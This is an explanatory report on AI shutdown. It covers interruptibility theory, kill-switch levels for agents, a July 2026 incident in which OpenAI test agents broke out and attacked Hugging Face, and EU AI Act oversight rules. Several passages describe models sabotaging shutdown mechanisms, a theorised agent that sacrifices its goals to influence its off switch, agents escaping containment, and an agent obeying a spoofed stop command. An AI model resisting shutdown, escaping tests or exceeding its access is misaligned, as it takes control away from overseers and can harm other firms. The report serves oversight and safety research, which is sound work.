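A machine that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points by crossing a courtyard and 8 by taking a corridor, but staff stop it in the courtyard half the time, and then it earns nothing. If the robot averages the points it received on each route, it rates the courtyard at 5 and switches to the corridor, where nobody stops it.

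Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem, called *safe interruptibility*, in 2016. They treated an interruption as temporarily forcing the machine to behave differently. Some learning methods, known as off-policy methods, rate a move by the best possible continuation, even if the machine did something else next. Such a method still rates the courtyard at 10, so the robot keeps crossing it and staff can keep stopping it there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result as showing that these methods can learn the same behaviour as they would without interruptions, provided that interruptions are not too frequent. This removes a bias in learning, but it doesn't give a machine that already understands its off switch a reason not to disable it.

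### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) sets a narrower target than corrigibility. The machine should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley uses three theorems to explain why this is hard.

In the first, the machine can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. If it prefers what happens when it stays on, it will try to prevent the press. If it prefers what happens when it shuts down, it will try to cause it. The proof makes six assumptions about the machine:

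- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
- It does not care, in itself, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- Shifting probability between prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are consistent, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
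- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

The machine would be safe if it had no preference about when it shuts down, but the second theorem shows that such indifference will be rare. The theorem keeps the assumptions about other options and consistency and adds *completeness*, which means that for any two prospects, the machine either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal.

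Thornley's example is a machine that discovers facts. It can have a short or a long life and discover between zero and five facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If it ranks a short life with three facts equal to a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that same long life. It can therefore rank each short life equal to at most one long life, so in at least 30 of the 36 pairs it prefers one life to the other and has a reason to interfere with the button.

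The third theorem concerns a machine that loses something by interfering with the button, such as time away from its task. It again assumes completeness, consistency and independence from other options. It also assumes that numbers can represent how far the machine achieves its goals at each step, and that the machine's preferences depend only on those numbers and when the button is pressed. The machine must be at least slightly patient, meaning that it sometimes accepts less now for more later. Such a machine will sometimes sacrifice part of its goal now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. This is a serious problem because long projects require patience.

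Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes a machine that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. A machine that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying the request and evading it.

The objection weakens the case that resistance is likely, but it holds only if the machine cares about people's wishes, and Thornley doubts that developers can reliably instil this. Even a simple aversion to interfering with the shutdown button requires the machine to understand what people count as interference. For example, it must recognise that manipulating a user to avoid shutdown is interference, but avoiding shutdown by satisfying the user is not.

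### A machine with no preference about when it stops

The second theorem depends on completeness, so Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training machines to violate it. People often violate it too. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. This person doesn't rank pistachio and plain mint equally, because if they did, they would always choose mint with chips over pistachio.

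The proposal is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the machine. The machine has preferences between many lives of the same length, but it has none between lives of different lengths and chooses between those at random, however good or bad either one is. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* calls the intended result neutrality, meaning that the machine never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley compares such a machine to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment.

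To train this behaviour, developers give the machine less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time, and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. To do well, it then has to choose between lengths at random. Unlike the off-switch game, the method doesn't require the machine to care about people or trust their judgment. Even a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips should allow shutdown if its preferences have this form.

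A standard objection is that someone could exploit a machine with incomplete preferences by offering it a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that end with it paying for something it could have had for free. The machine might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but an engineer only needs to be able to build a machine that does it.

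Thorstad argues that neutrality has significant drawbacks. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where they could press a button to delay shutdown. Suppose a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the longer game offers more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral one chooses at random between the long and short games, even if the long game offers a thousand times as many coins.

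The trained agents scored well on the researchers' measure of usefulness, which compares the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. The researchers recognise that this measure does not count what an agent loses by choosing a short run. That loss matters most for long tasks, where a user would want the machine to keep itself running.

### Giving the stop command absolute priority

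Benavoli and colleagues accept that the machine will rank its options, and they try to make obedience rank highest. They assume that the machine can rank its options consistently and that the value of obeying a stop command doesn't depend on the task. The machine's total value is then the value of its task plus a bonus for obeying. The bonus has to depend on what the human has said, so that the machine doesn't block a shutdown someone has ordered or cause one nobody wants.

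Any finite bonus for obedience can prove too small. If a task is worth up to 100 points, a bonus of 150 outweighs one task but not always two. With an infinite bonus, an obedient machine could no longer distinguish a good result from a poor one, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 100.

The proposed solution is a *lexicographic* ranking, in which the machine first compares its options by whether they comply with the command and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of progress on the task can then outweigh a stop command, but the machine can still choose the best way to do its job when nobody has told it to stop.

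Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this ranking into the machine, because the machine might not learn it correctly from examples of people's choices. If the examples don't record whether the person had ordered a shutdown, the machine will learn whichever response was more common.

Absolute priority suits the rule "shut down when told" better than most other rules because it is clearer. A machine that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. The people around the machine must still be able to handle the stop, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

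If a machine can never be completely sure that its shutdown mechanism will work, it might spend all its time making the mechanism slightly more reliable, because even a tiny improvement would outweigh any task. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement the ranking and how to prevent a machine from preparing now to interfere with the button later.

### A machine that wants to shut down

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, reverses the usual aim by making shutdown the AI's main goal, an idea others had suggested before. An AI with only this goal would switch itself off without doing any work, so Conitzer makes shutdown difficult and gives the AI a useful task as its second goal. The AI does the task unless it becomes capable enough to reach the switch, in which case it shuts itself down, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

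The AI runs inside two sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what it can affect. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the shutdown button lies just outside it. Any ability that would worry the developers should also let the AI reach the button. For example, they could tell the AI about a website that shuts it down on the first visit. If it gained unrestricted access to the web, it could visit the site and shut itself down.

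Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI. It makes four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test an AI between those two levels before they try anything more powerful.
- That AI will escape and press the button immediately.
- The developers will then immediately stop creating more powerful AI.

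Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". Developers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and progress could not come in large jumps. The AI might delay its shutdown to finish its task, or shut down in a destructive way. It might also create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. If it works for years before finding the button, people could come to depend on it.

The last assumption is that people will treat the shutdown as a warning, and competition makes that hard to rely on. A company whose AI keeps shutting down has an obvious reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. The safety valve still has one advantage over an ordinary off switch, which is that nobody has to recognise the danger in time to stop that particular AI.

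### What developers ask of their models

Developers have started to include acceptance of shutdown in their published principles. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct requires it of the company's own models. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had earlier committed to building subordinate, controllable systems.

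A written principle affects a model only if training makes the model act on it. *The Veto Variable* describes the researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable. This training would work only if the behaviour carried over to situations unlike those in training.

A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad discusses, suggests that a trained model might not let itself be shut down. They assume that the model is equally likely to learn any goal that produces the right behaviour in training. In some new situations, most of those goals favour carrying on, because there are many ways to continue and only one way to shut down. Thorstad replies that models do not learn like this, and gives the example of a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake. It is unlikely to steal an albino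 snake, even if it has never come across one.

Thorstad is right that the goals are not equally likely, but that doesn't show that acceptance of shutdown will carry over as reliably as a rule against theft. Language models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, and Perez concludes that research on this resistance has made real progress but has not found a robust solution. For now, developers also need switches outside the model, which can work regardless of what the model prefers.

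## AI agents: where they can be switched off, and how the July 2026 breach ended

A switch outside the model can work because a language model produces only text. If someone asks an AI agent to send an email, the model writes a request, and a program with access to the mail account carries it out. Perez points out that even output resisting shutdown has no effect until a program executes it. People can therefore halt an agent by stopping the program, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes next. However, these parts often belong to different firms, and stopping one may leave the others running.

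### Six places to stop an agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers and pay refunds. The model runs on its developer's servers. A separate program, often called a *harness*, runs on a cloud provider's machine, passes messages to the model and carries out the model's requests. To pay a refund, the harness presents a *credential*, such as a password or digital key, to the shop's bank.

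*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes such points as levels of intervention. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has the technical control to shut that part down and may not be the AI's developer. The table applies this idea to six levels and counts time from when someone gives the order.

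| Level | Who usually holds the switch | How fast it works | What else it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The model's provider | At once for new output | One customer's other work, or every customer's |
| Harness | The firm using the agent, or its cloud provider | Once the order reaches the program | Other tasks in the same program |
| Credentials | The firm using the agent, or the service that accepts them | At the next check, though some stay valid until they expire | Anyone else using the same credentials |
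| Network | A network operator, cloud provider or the firm under attack | Almost at once for a blocked connection | Traffic from one address or from many |
| Data centre | Its operator or the power company | Almost at once for a power cut, longer for an orderly shutdown | Every customer on those machines |
| Chip | The data centre's operator | Almost at once if disconnected | Everything running on that chip |

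None of these switches reliably stops everything. If the model's provider cuts off the shop, the harness may still pay a refund that the model has already requested. If the shop blocks one payment service, the harness may try another. Someone can restart the program on a different server. A power cut stops everything in the building, but it doesn't reverse any refunds and may destroy the logs that investigators need.

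Most levels offer both narrow and broad stops. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend asking which stop would end the incident with the least disruption. If a customer is misusing a commercial model, blocking that customer's access may be enough. If an agent has escaped from a test without its operator's knowledge, several broader stops may be necessary. Whoever orders them needs to know where the activity comes from, who owns each switch, how to reach that owner, and how to verify that the stop worked.

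Some stops have to be automatic because people react too slowly. The trade publication TechTarget recommends kill switches that take effect within fractions of a second and circuit breakers that halt an agent when it exceeds a limit on spending or request rate. If an agent makes five changes a second and a person takes two minutes to read an alert and respond, the agent makes 600 changes in the meantime. An automatic limit of 50 changes would stop it after ten seconds.

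### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

Telling an agent to accept shutdown is not a reliable safeguard. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, made most models more likely to resist.

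These trials show that models can resist, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. The researchers designed the situations to provoke resistance, and models often suspect they are being tested. In a separate benchmark with realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance was about 16%, which is still too high for a last-resort safeguard.

TechTarget therefore advises firms to put the switch in separate control software, outside both the model's reasoning and the harness. It argues that an agent that can ignore a stop command will do so, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. But the advice makes sense even for an agent that never resists, because a program that has crashed or is stuck in a loop may not process a request to stop.

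Separation also depends on the agent's permissions. The shop's agent needs access to refunds, but it shouldn't have an administrator's account that could change the stop software or create new credentials. Security engineers use the term *least privilege* for giving a program only the access its task requires. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes least privilege and interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. It also warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which makes it harder for people to check whether the oversight works.

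A switch in separate software needs a connection to the agent, which can fail. TechTarget suggests that the agent should lock itself or switch to a limited mode if it loses contact with the control software, much as a valve in a chemical plant closes when the power fails. The drawback is that a network fault, or anyone who deliberately breaks the connection, can then stop a healthy agent. Firms should also run shutdown drills to measure the response time and confirm that the agent's credentials no longer work.

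### Off-switches in chips

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the switch in the hardware that runs AI models. The same year, Petrie and Onni Aarne described a version in which an AI chip needs "occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator" to keep operating. Perez notes that this reverses the default, in which a chip runs until somebody stops it. Under this scheme, the chip stops unless somebody renews its permission, much as a train with a dead man's switch stops when the driver lets go.

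How long each permission lasts determines how fast the switch works. Suppose every chip must renew its permission weekly, with renewals spread evenly over the week. If the regulator refuses all renewals, the average chip stops after three and a half days and the last one after seven. Hourly permissions would cut the average to half an hour, but an hour-long failure of the renewal service would then stop every chip that depended on it.

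Such a switch is also blunt, because a chip may serve many customers and refusing its permission stops all their work. It suits slow decisions, such as whether a firm that has ignored a safety order may keep using its chips. For a single misbehaving agent, revoking a credential is faster and disrupts fewer people. Somebody must decide whether to renew each permission, and they still need good evidence about what the chips are doing.

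### How the July 2026 breach ended

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Perez cites an independent investigation that counted about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

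Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through monitoring software that uses language models to sort security alerts (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Staff closed the weaknesses, removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. When the company published its account on 16 July, it still did not know which model had driven the attack. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

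Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran an openly available model on their own machines and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers to 11 July. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff began stopping the tests. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the connection on 21 July. OpenAI therefore identified its agents as the source nine days after the first commands and four days after Hugging Face's public account.

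Hugging Face had evidence of the attack but controlled only its own machines. OpenAI could stop the model and the tests but did not know that its agents were attacking another company. Removing the agents from Hugging Face's systems did not switch them off, and they remained active inside OpenAI's research systems until at least 19 July. Even a government with the legal power to order a stop would not have known which company to contact.

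Teams within OpenAI also had different information. In late May, one team had seen agents using the internet without permission. After an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected service and testing resumed, but the people leading that response did not know the significance of the agents' earlier activity. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. A faster switch would have made little difference in the eight days before the alert, because OpenAI did not know it needed to use one.

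Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this kind of fragmented responsibility the "many hands problem" and argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not adequately solve it. Computer security faced similar difficulties with the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008. Antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers cooperated voluntarily to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

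The Singapore Consensus also lists traceable identity among its principles. If every agent carried an identifier linked to its operator, a company under attack would know whom to contact. This would help most with agents that behave as their operators intended, since an agent using someone else's account might not reveal its own identifier.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Suppose the shop's agent is refunding 1,000 customers for a faulty kettle, and a manager stops the program after 400 payments. The refunds may still be in disorder:

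- A scheduled task may restart the agent at midnight.
- The agent may already have emailed all 1,000 customers to say that their money is on its way.
- A copy of the agent may still be running on another server.
- The bank may have paid customer 401 before the shop's records showed the payment.

The agent is in a safe state only when it will start nothing new without a person's decision and staff know what it has already done and can deal with the consequences. The manager could first disable the scheduled tasks and the credentials for new payments. Staff can then cancel the payment in progress or let it finish, and save the logs where the agent cannot change them. They should shut down the program and its copies only after these steps. If they cut the power first, they may lose the record of payment 401, and a restart could pay that customer twice.

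An orderly shutdown takes time, so it is the wrong choice if the agent is sending money to thieves. TechTarget distinguishes a *hard stop*, which immediately cuts the agent's connections and credentials, from a *quarantine*, which suspends a task so it can resume later. A pause that ends automatically, like the one proposed for truck brakes, would suit a brief false alarm but not an agent with an unexplained fault.

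*Rollback* can repair some of the damage by restoring files or a database to an earlier state. It is easiest if the software groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But it can also erase other people's work. If the shop restores its noon database at 2 pm, it loses two hours of genuine orders unless it has recorded them elsewhere. The shop also can't roll back an email a customer has read or a payment the customer has spent.

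For actions like these, Perez proposes a delay before the effect becomes irreversible. A bank could hold a transfer, a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable, and a mail program could hold messages before sending them. Perez would limit delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, and make exceptions where waiting would be dangerous. Institutions should also keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them.

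### Whose stop command counts

An agent that stops too readily is also a hazard. Perez describes a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026) by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, in which a stranger changed their display name to match an agent owner's name. The agent followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges. It had relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the conversation.

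A secure stop command requires checking who sent it (*authentication*) and whether that person may order this action (*authorisation*). One common method of authentication is a digital signature, which the sender makes with a secret key and the receiving software checks with a matching public key. The command should also identify the agent and include a time or a single-use number, to prevent someone from recording a genuine command and sending it again later. Perez wants these checks to run outside the agent, so that the agent can't decide whether a valid command applies to it or disable the mechanism that enforces the command.

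Strict checks can also block someone with a good reason to intervene. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. For agents that control physical equipment, Perez would require a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use, like an escalator's stop button.

For agents that work only in software, the strictness of the check could depend on the action. A firm might let many employees pause an agent but only a few restart it, delete its files or transfer control. This would limit the harm from a stolen password without making employees wait for a senior manager in every emergency. In the display-name case, a pause would have been much easier to undo than the deletion of files and the transfer of privileges.

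### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also examined what happens when AI systems of all kinds cause harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents following fixed instructions. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

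In 972 of these incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, a private organisation such as the developer stopped it in 76 cases, a government agency in 58, a court in 41, and a platform or cloud provider in 34. A technical cut-off built into the system stopped it in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. Perez classified the missing element as either legal or institutional authority to use an existing means of stopping, or technology that somebody would have had to build:

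| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The pattern for agents was similar to that for physical harm, with authority missing in only 14% of cases. A new legal power to order a stop might therefore help against a biased risk score but do little about an agent that nobody has the technical means to halt.

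The 80% figure comes from a database of reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to make the news, so the figure is not an estimate of how often people fail to stop AI systems in general. It also depends on what counts as a stop. Perez includes Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after the fatal crash in Tempe. But when a security robot hit a child in a shopping mall and the mall withdrew its robots within days, Perez counted no stop because the harm was already complete. It is hard to see how the two cases differ, since Uber also acted after the harm was done.

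In about 80% of incidents, the two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. This measure can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules fixed in advance and personally decided those involving agents or physical harm. Perez also checked 24 cases, chosen for their difficulty, on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

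The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain. Perez has no measure of how consistently the models made that distinction, and the models were instructed to count deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as cases of missing authority. Someone who thinks the main problem is the lack of reliable screening technology would reclassify many of these cases as missing technology.

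The data also provide little evidence about the software agents that firms now use. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved systems that Perez classified as agents, a category that includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. The 14% figure is based on 35 of those 120, and of the 30 where technology was missing, six involved software agents.

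## The EU AI Act: a duty to build in a stop and a right to override

Perez found that harmful AI systems often kept running because nobody had the authority to stop them or because the necessary technology was missing. Under the EU AI Act, firms that supply high-risk AI systems will have to build in a way to stop them, and organisations that use them will have to give somebody the authority to intervene. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

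An AI system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulized product, such as a medical device, or because the Act lists its use, such as recruitment or law enforcement. The *provider* develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it in its work. For example, a supermarket chain, the deployer, might buy software from a provider to score job applicants from 0 to 100. The software rejects anyone below 40, invites anyone above 80 to an interview, and leaves the rest to a recruiter. The system would still be high-risk if a recruiter approved every decision, because human involvement doesn't affect the classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

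### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, sets out the rules on human oversight. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, even if someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

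Article 14(4) lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The table gives examples of how the two companies could make each one possible.

| The overseer must be able to | The software firm could provide | The supermarket chain could arrange |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | A list of jobs it has tested the tool on, and an alert if scores suddenly shift | Training, and someone to watch the alerts |
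| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the application before the score | Practice cases with some wrong scores |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The main reasons for each score | Enough time to read applications |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output | Editable decisions, and a delay before rejection emails go out | Permission to depart from the score without a penalty |
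| (e) Interrupt the system | A stop button that also holds back queued emails | A named person on duty, and recruiters who can take over |

Point (b) only requires the provider to help overseers remain aware of this bias, not to show that they catch the software's errors. It also leaves out the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which the bail judges showed.

Under point (d), the recruiter can decide not to use the tool for a particular applicant, ignore its score, or replace a rejection with an invitation. A reversal may come too late if the applicant has already accepted another job.

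Some deployers may prefer to check only the overall results. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, gives the example of software that decides salary increases, where the overseer checks that the results meet some standard of parity but does not review individual decisions. Point (d) refers to "any particular situation", which suggests that this would not be enough. But all five points apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue otherwise.

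### A safe state for a hiring tool

The stop button in point (e) must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state", a term that Article 14 does not define. A hiring tool that stops may still harm applicants. If it stops accepting applications on the last day for applying, people miss the deadline. If it stops scoring but keeps sending emails, it may reject people because of faulty scores. In a safe state, the tool would store new applications but send no decisions, and recruiters could see who had already received one. The employer would also have to extend its deadlines if the stop caused a delay.

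ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines a safe state as one that does not have or lead to "unwanted consequences or loss of control", and treats an uncertain state as unsafe. It also distinguishes safety from success. In its example, software that wrongly blocks a loan because it overestimates the risk that the borrower won't repay has failed, but is not necessarily in an unsafe state. This distinction is less helpful under the AI Act, which also protects fundamental rights. A tool that wrongly rejects applicants because of their sex does the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent.

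The specification is more useful on the *transfer of control* from one controller to another, in which one side must release the controls and the other must take them over. If the hiring tool stops on Friday evening and the recruiters start on Monday, nobody handles applications over the weekend. If the two overlap, the tool may reject someone whom a recruiter has just invited. ISO/IEC recommends designing the handover to reduce such uncertainty, with as little interruption as possible. Designers should also plan for a change of state that fails. The system might return to its previous state and try again, but if an emergency stop failed, this would set the faulty tool running again.

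The *cost of control* includes the time and other resources an intervention uses, as well as its side effects. Suppose the tool handles 2,000 applications a week and a recruiter needs six minutes for each. Taking over would require 200 hours a week, or five full-time recruiters. If the chain has let its recruiters go, pressing the stop button also stops its hiring, and managers will be reluctant to press it. Under TS 8200, designers should consider this cost, but the document is only guidance, and following it does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

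### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in security camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

The reviewers need to work independently for the second check to add much. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it six times out of ten, both will confirm 6%. The second check also increases the number of correct matches rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of correct matches, the pair will reject nearly 10%.

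EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A mistaken match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the check where people most need it.

### When the deployer must suspend the system

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The supermarket chain must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the chain has reason to believe that using the hiring tool as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend the tool and, without undue delay, inform the software firm or distributor and the national market surveillance authority.

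This threshold is low, but the Act doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Suppose that in its first week the tool rejects 30 of 50 women and 22 of 50 equally qualified men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine, so a manager may want to wait for more data. If the same rates continue for ten weeks, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but by then the tool will have rejected 80 more women than it would have at the men's rate. The Act's wording favours suspending early. That makes sense if recruiters can take over, but suspending a tool that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to treat first could itself be dangerous.

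The Act also lets the chain decide who may order the suspension. A recruiter might be allowed to override one score but not to switch off the tool in every shop. As with an AI agent, the chain could let any recruiter pause the tool but allow only a senior manager to order the longer suspension.

Article 26 sets no conditions for resuming use after a suspension. Unlike an airline with a grounded 737 MAX, the chain could restart its hiring tool as soon as its managers decided that the gap was due to chance. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI governance and found none with a complete account of when operation may resume.

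The Act is more specific about police who use biometric identification on recorded footage to search for a suspect. With some exceptions, they must request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority in advance or within 48 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it.

### Can people do what the Act expects?

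The legal scholar Melanie Fink analyses Article 14 by looking at the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment. According to Leiden University (2026), Fink cautions against assuming that human oversight automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. A recruiter may have the authority and training to override an AI tool but still miss its errors if a manager expects 300 decisions a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each.

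Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, examined who had to oversee what, and when, under the Commission's original proposal. The final Act gives only general answers. People chosen by the deployer must oversee the system while it is in use. The Act does not specify whether they must watch continuously or only respond to alerts.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, points out that the Act also divides responsibility for preventing automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must make overseers aware of the bias, but the deployer controls the overseers' workload and targets. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* warns that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. For example, a recruiter whose bonus depends on speed has a reason to accept every score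 the system gives.

One answer is to test empirically whether oversight works, as *Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the proposed Act, recommended. The brief also recommended revising Article 14 to acknowledge that people often struggle to assess an algorithm's advice. The final article mentions automation bias but does not explicitly require such tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that the hiring tool has a stop button, but testers have to give recruiters wrong scores to find out whether they notice them.

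### Leaving the details to standards

Many of the missing details may come from *harmonised standards*, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these standards will help providers demonstrate compliance. There is a good case for this approach because Article 14 has to cover hiring software, face recognition and power grids, and could hardly set one reaction time for all of them. Standards are also easier to revise than laws.

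A draft standard on human oversight came out in August 2026, and the German standards body DIN invited comments until 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. Other sections cover reaction times, testing for automation bias, keeping biometric reviewers independent, and cases where a person cannot intervene in real time. The standard would fill several of the gaps in Article 14, but the draft has no section on restarting a system after a stop.

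Only one standard written for the Act, EN 18286, has reached the final stage. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standard became applicable on 14 October after the Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal. It covers how a provider manages quality across its organisation, so the software firm won't find instructions in it for designing a stop button.

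The standards bodies are trying to catch up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a fast-track procedure that lets a standard skip the formal vote if the consultation on the draft has a positive result. Comments from the consultation can then be addressed only in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the responsible committee warned that speeding up the process could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. If the oversight standard takes this route, a flaw pointed out in 2026 could remain in its first edition.

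The Commission also plans guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of deployers. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the duties begin

The delay in preparing standards was one reason the EU postponed the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, set new dates:

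| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers units sold later, as long as the provider lawfully supplied at least one unit of the same type and model in time. The software firm could therefore keep selling an unchanged hiring tool after December 2027 without adding a stop button, and the supermarket chain would have no duty under the Act to suspend it. If the tool is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives firms a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer.

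### Machines that move by themselves

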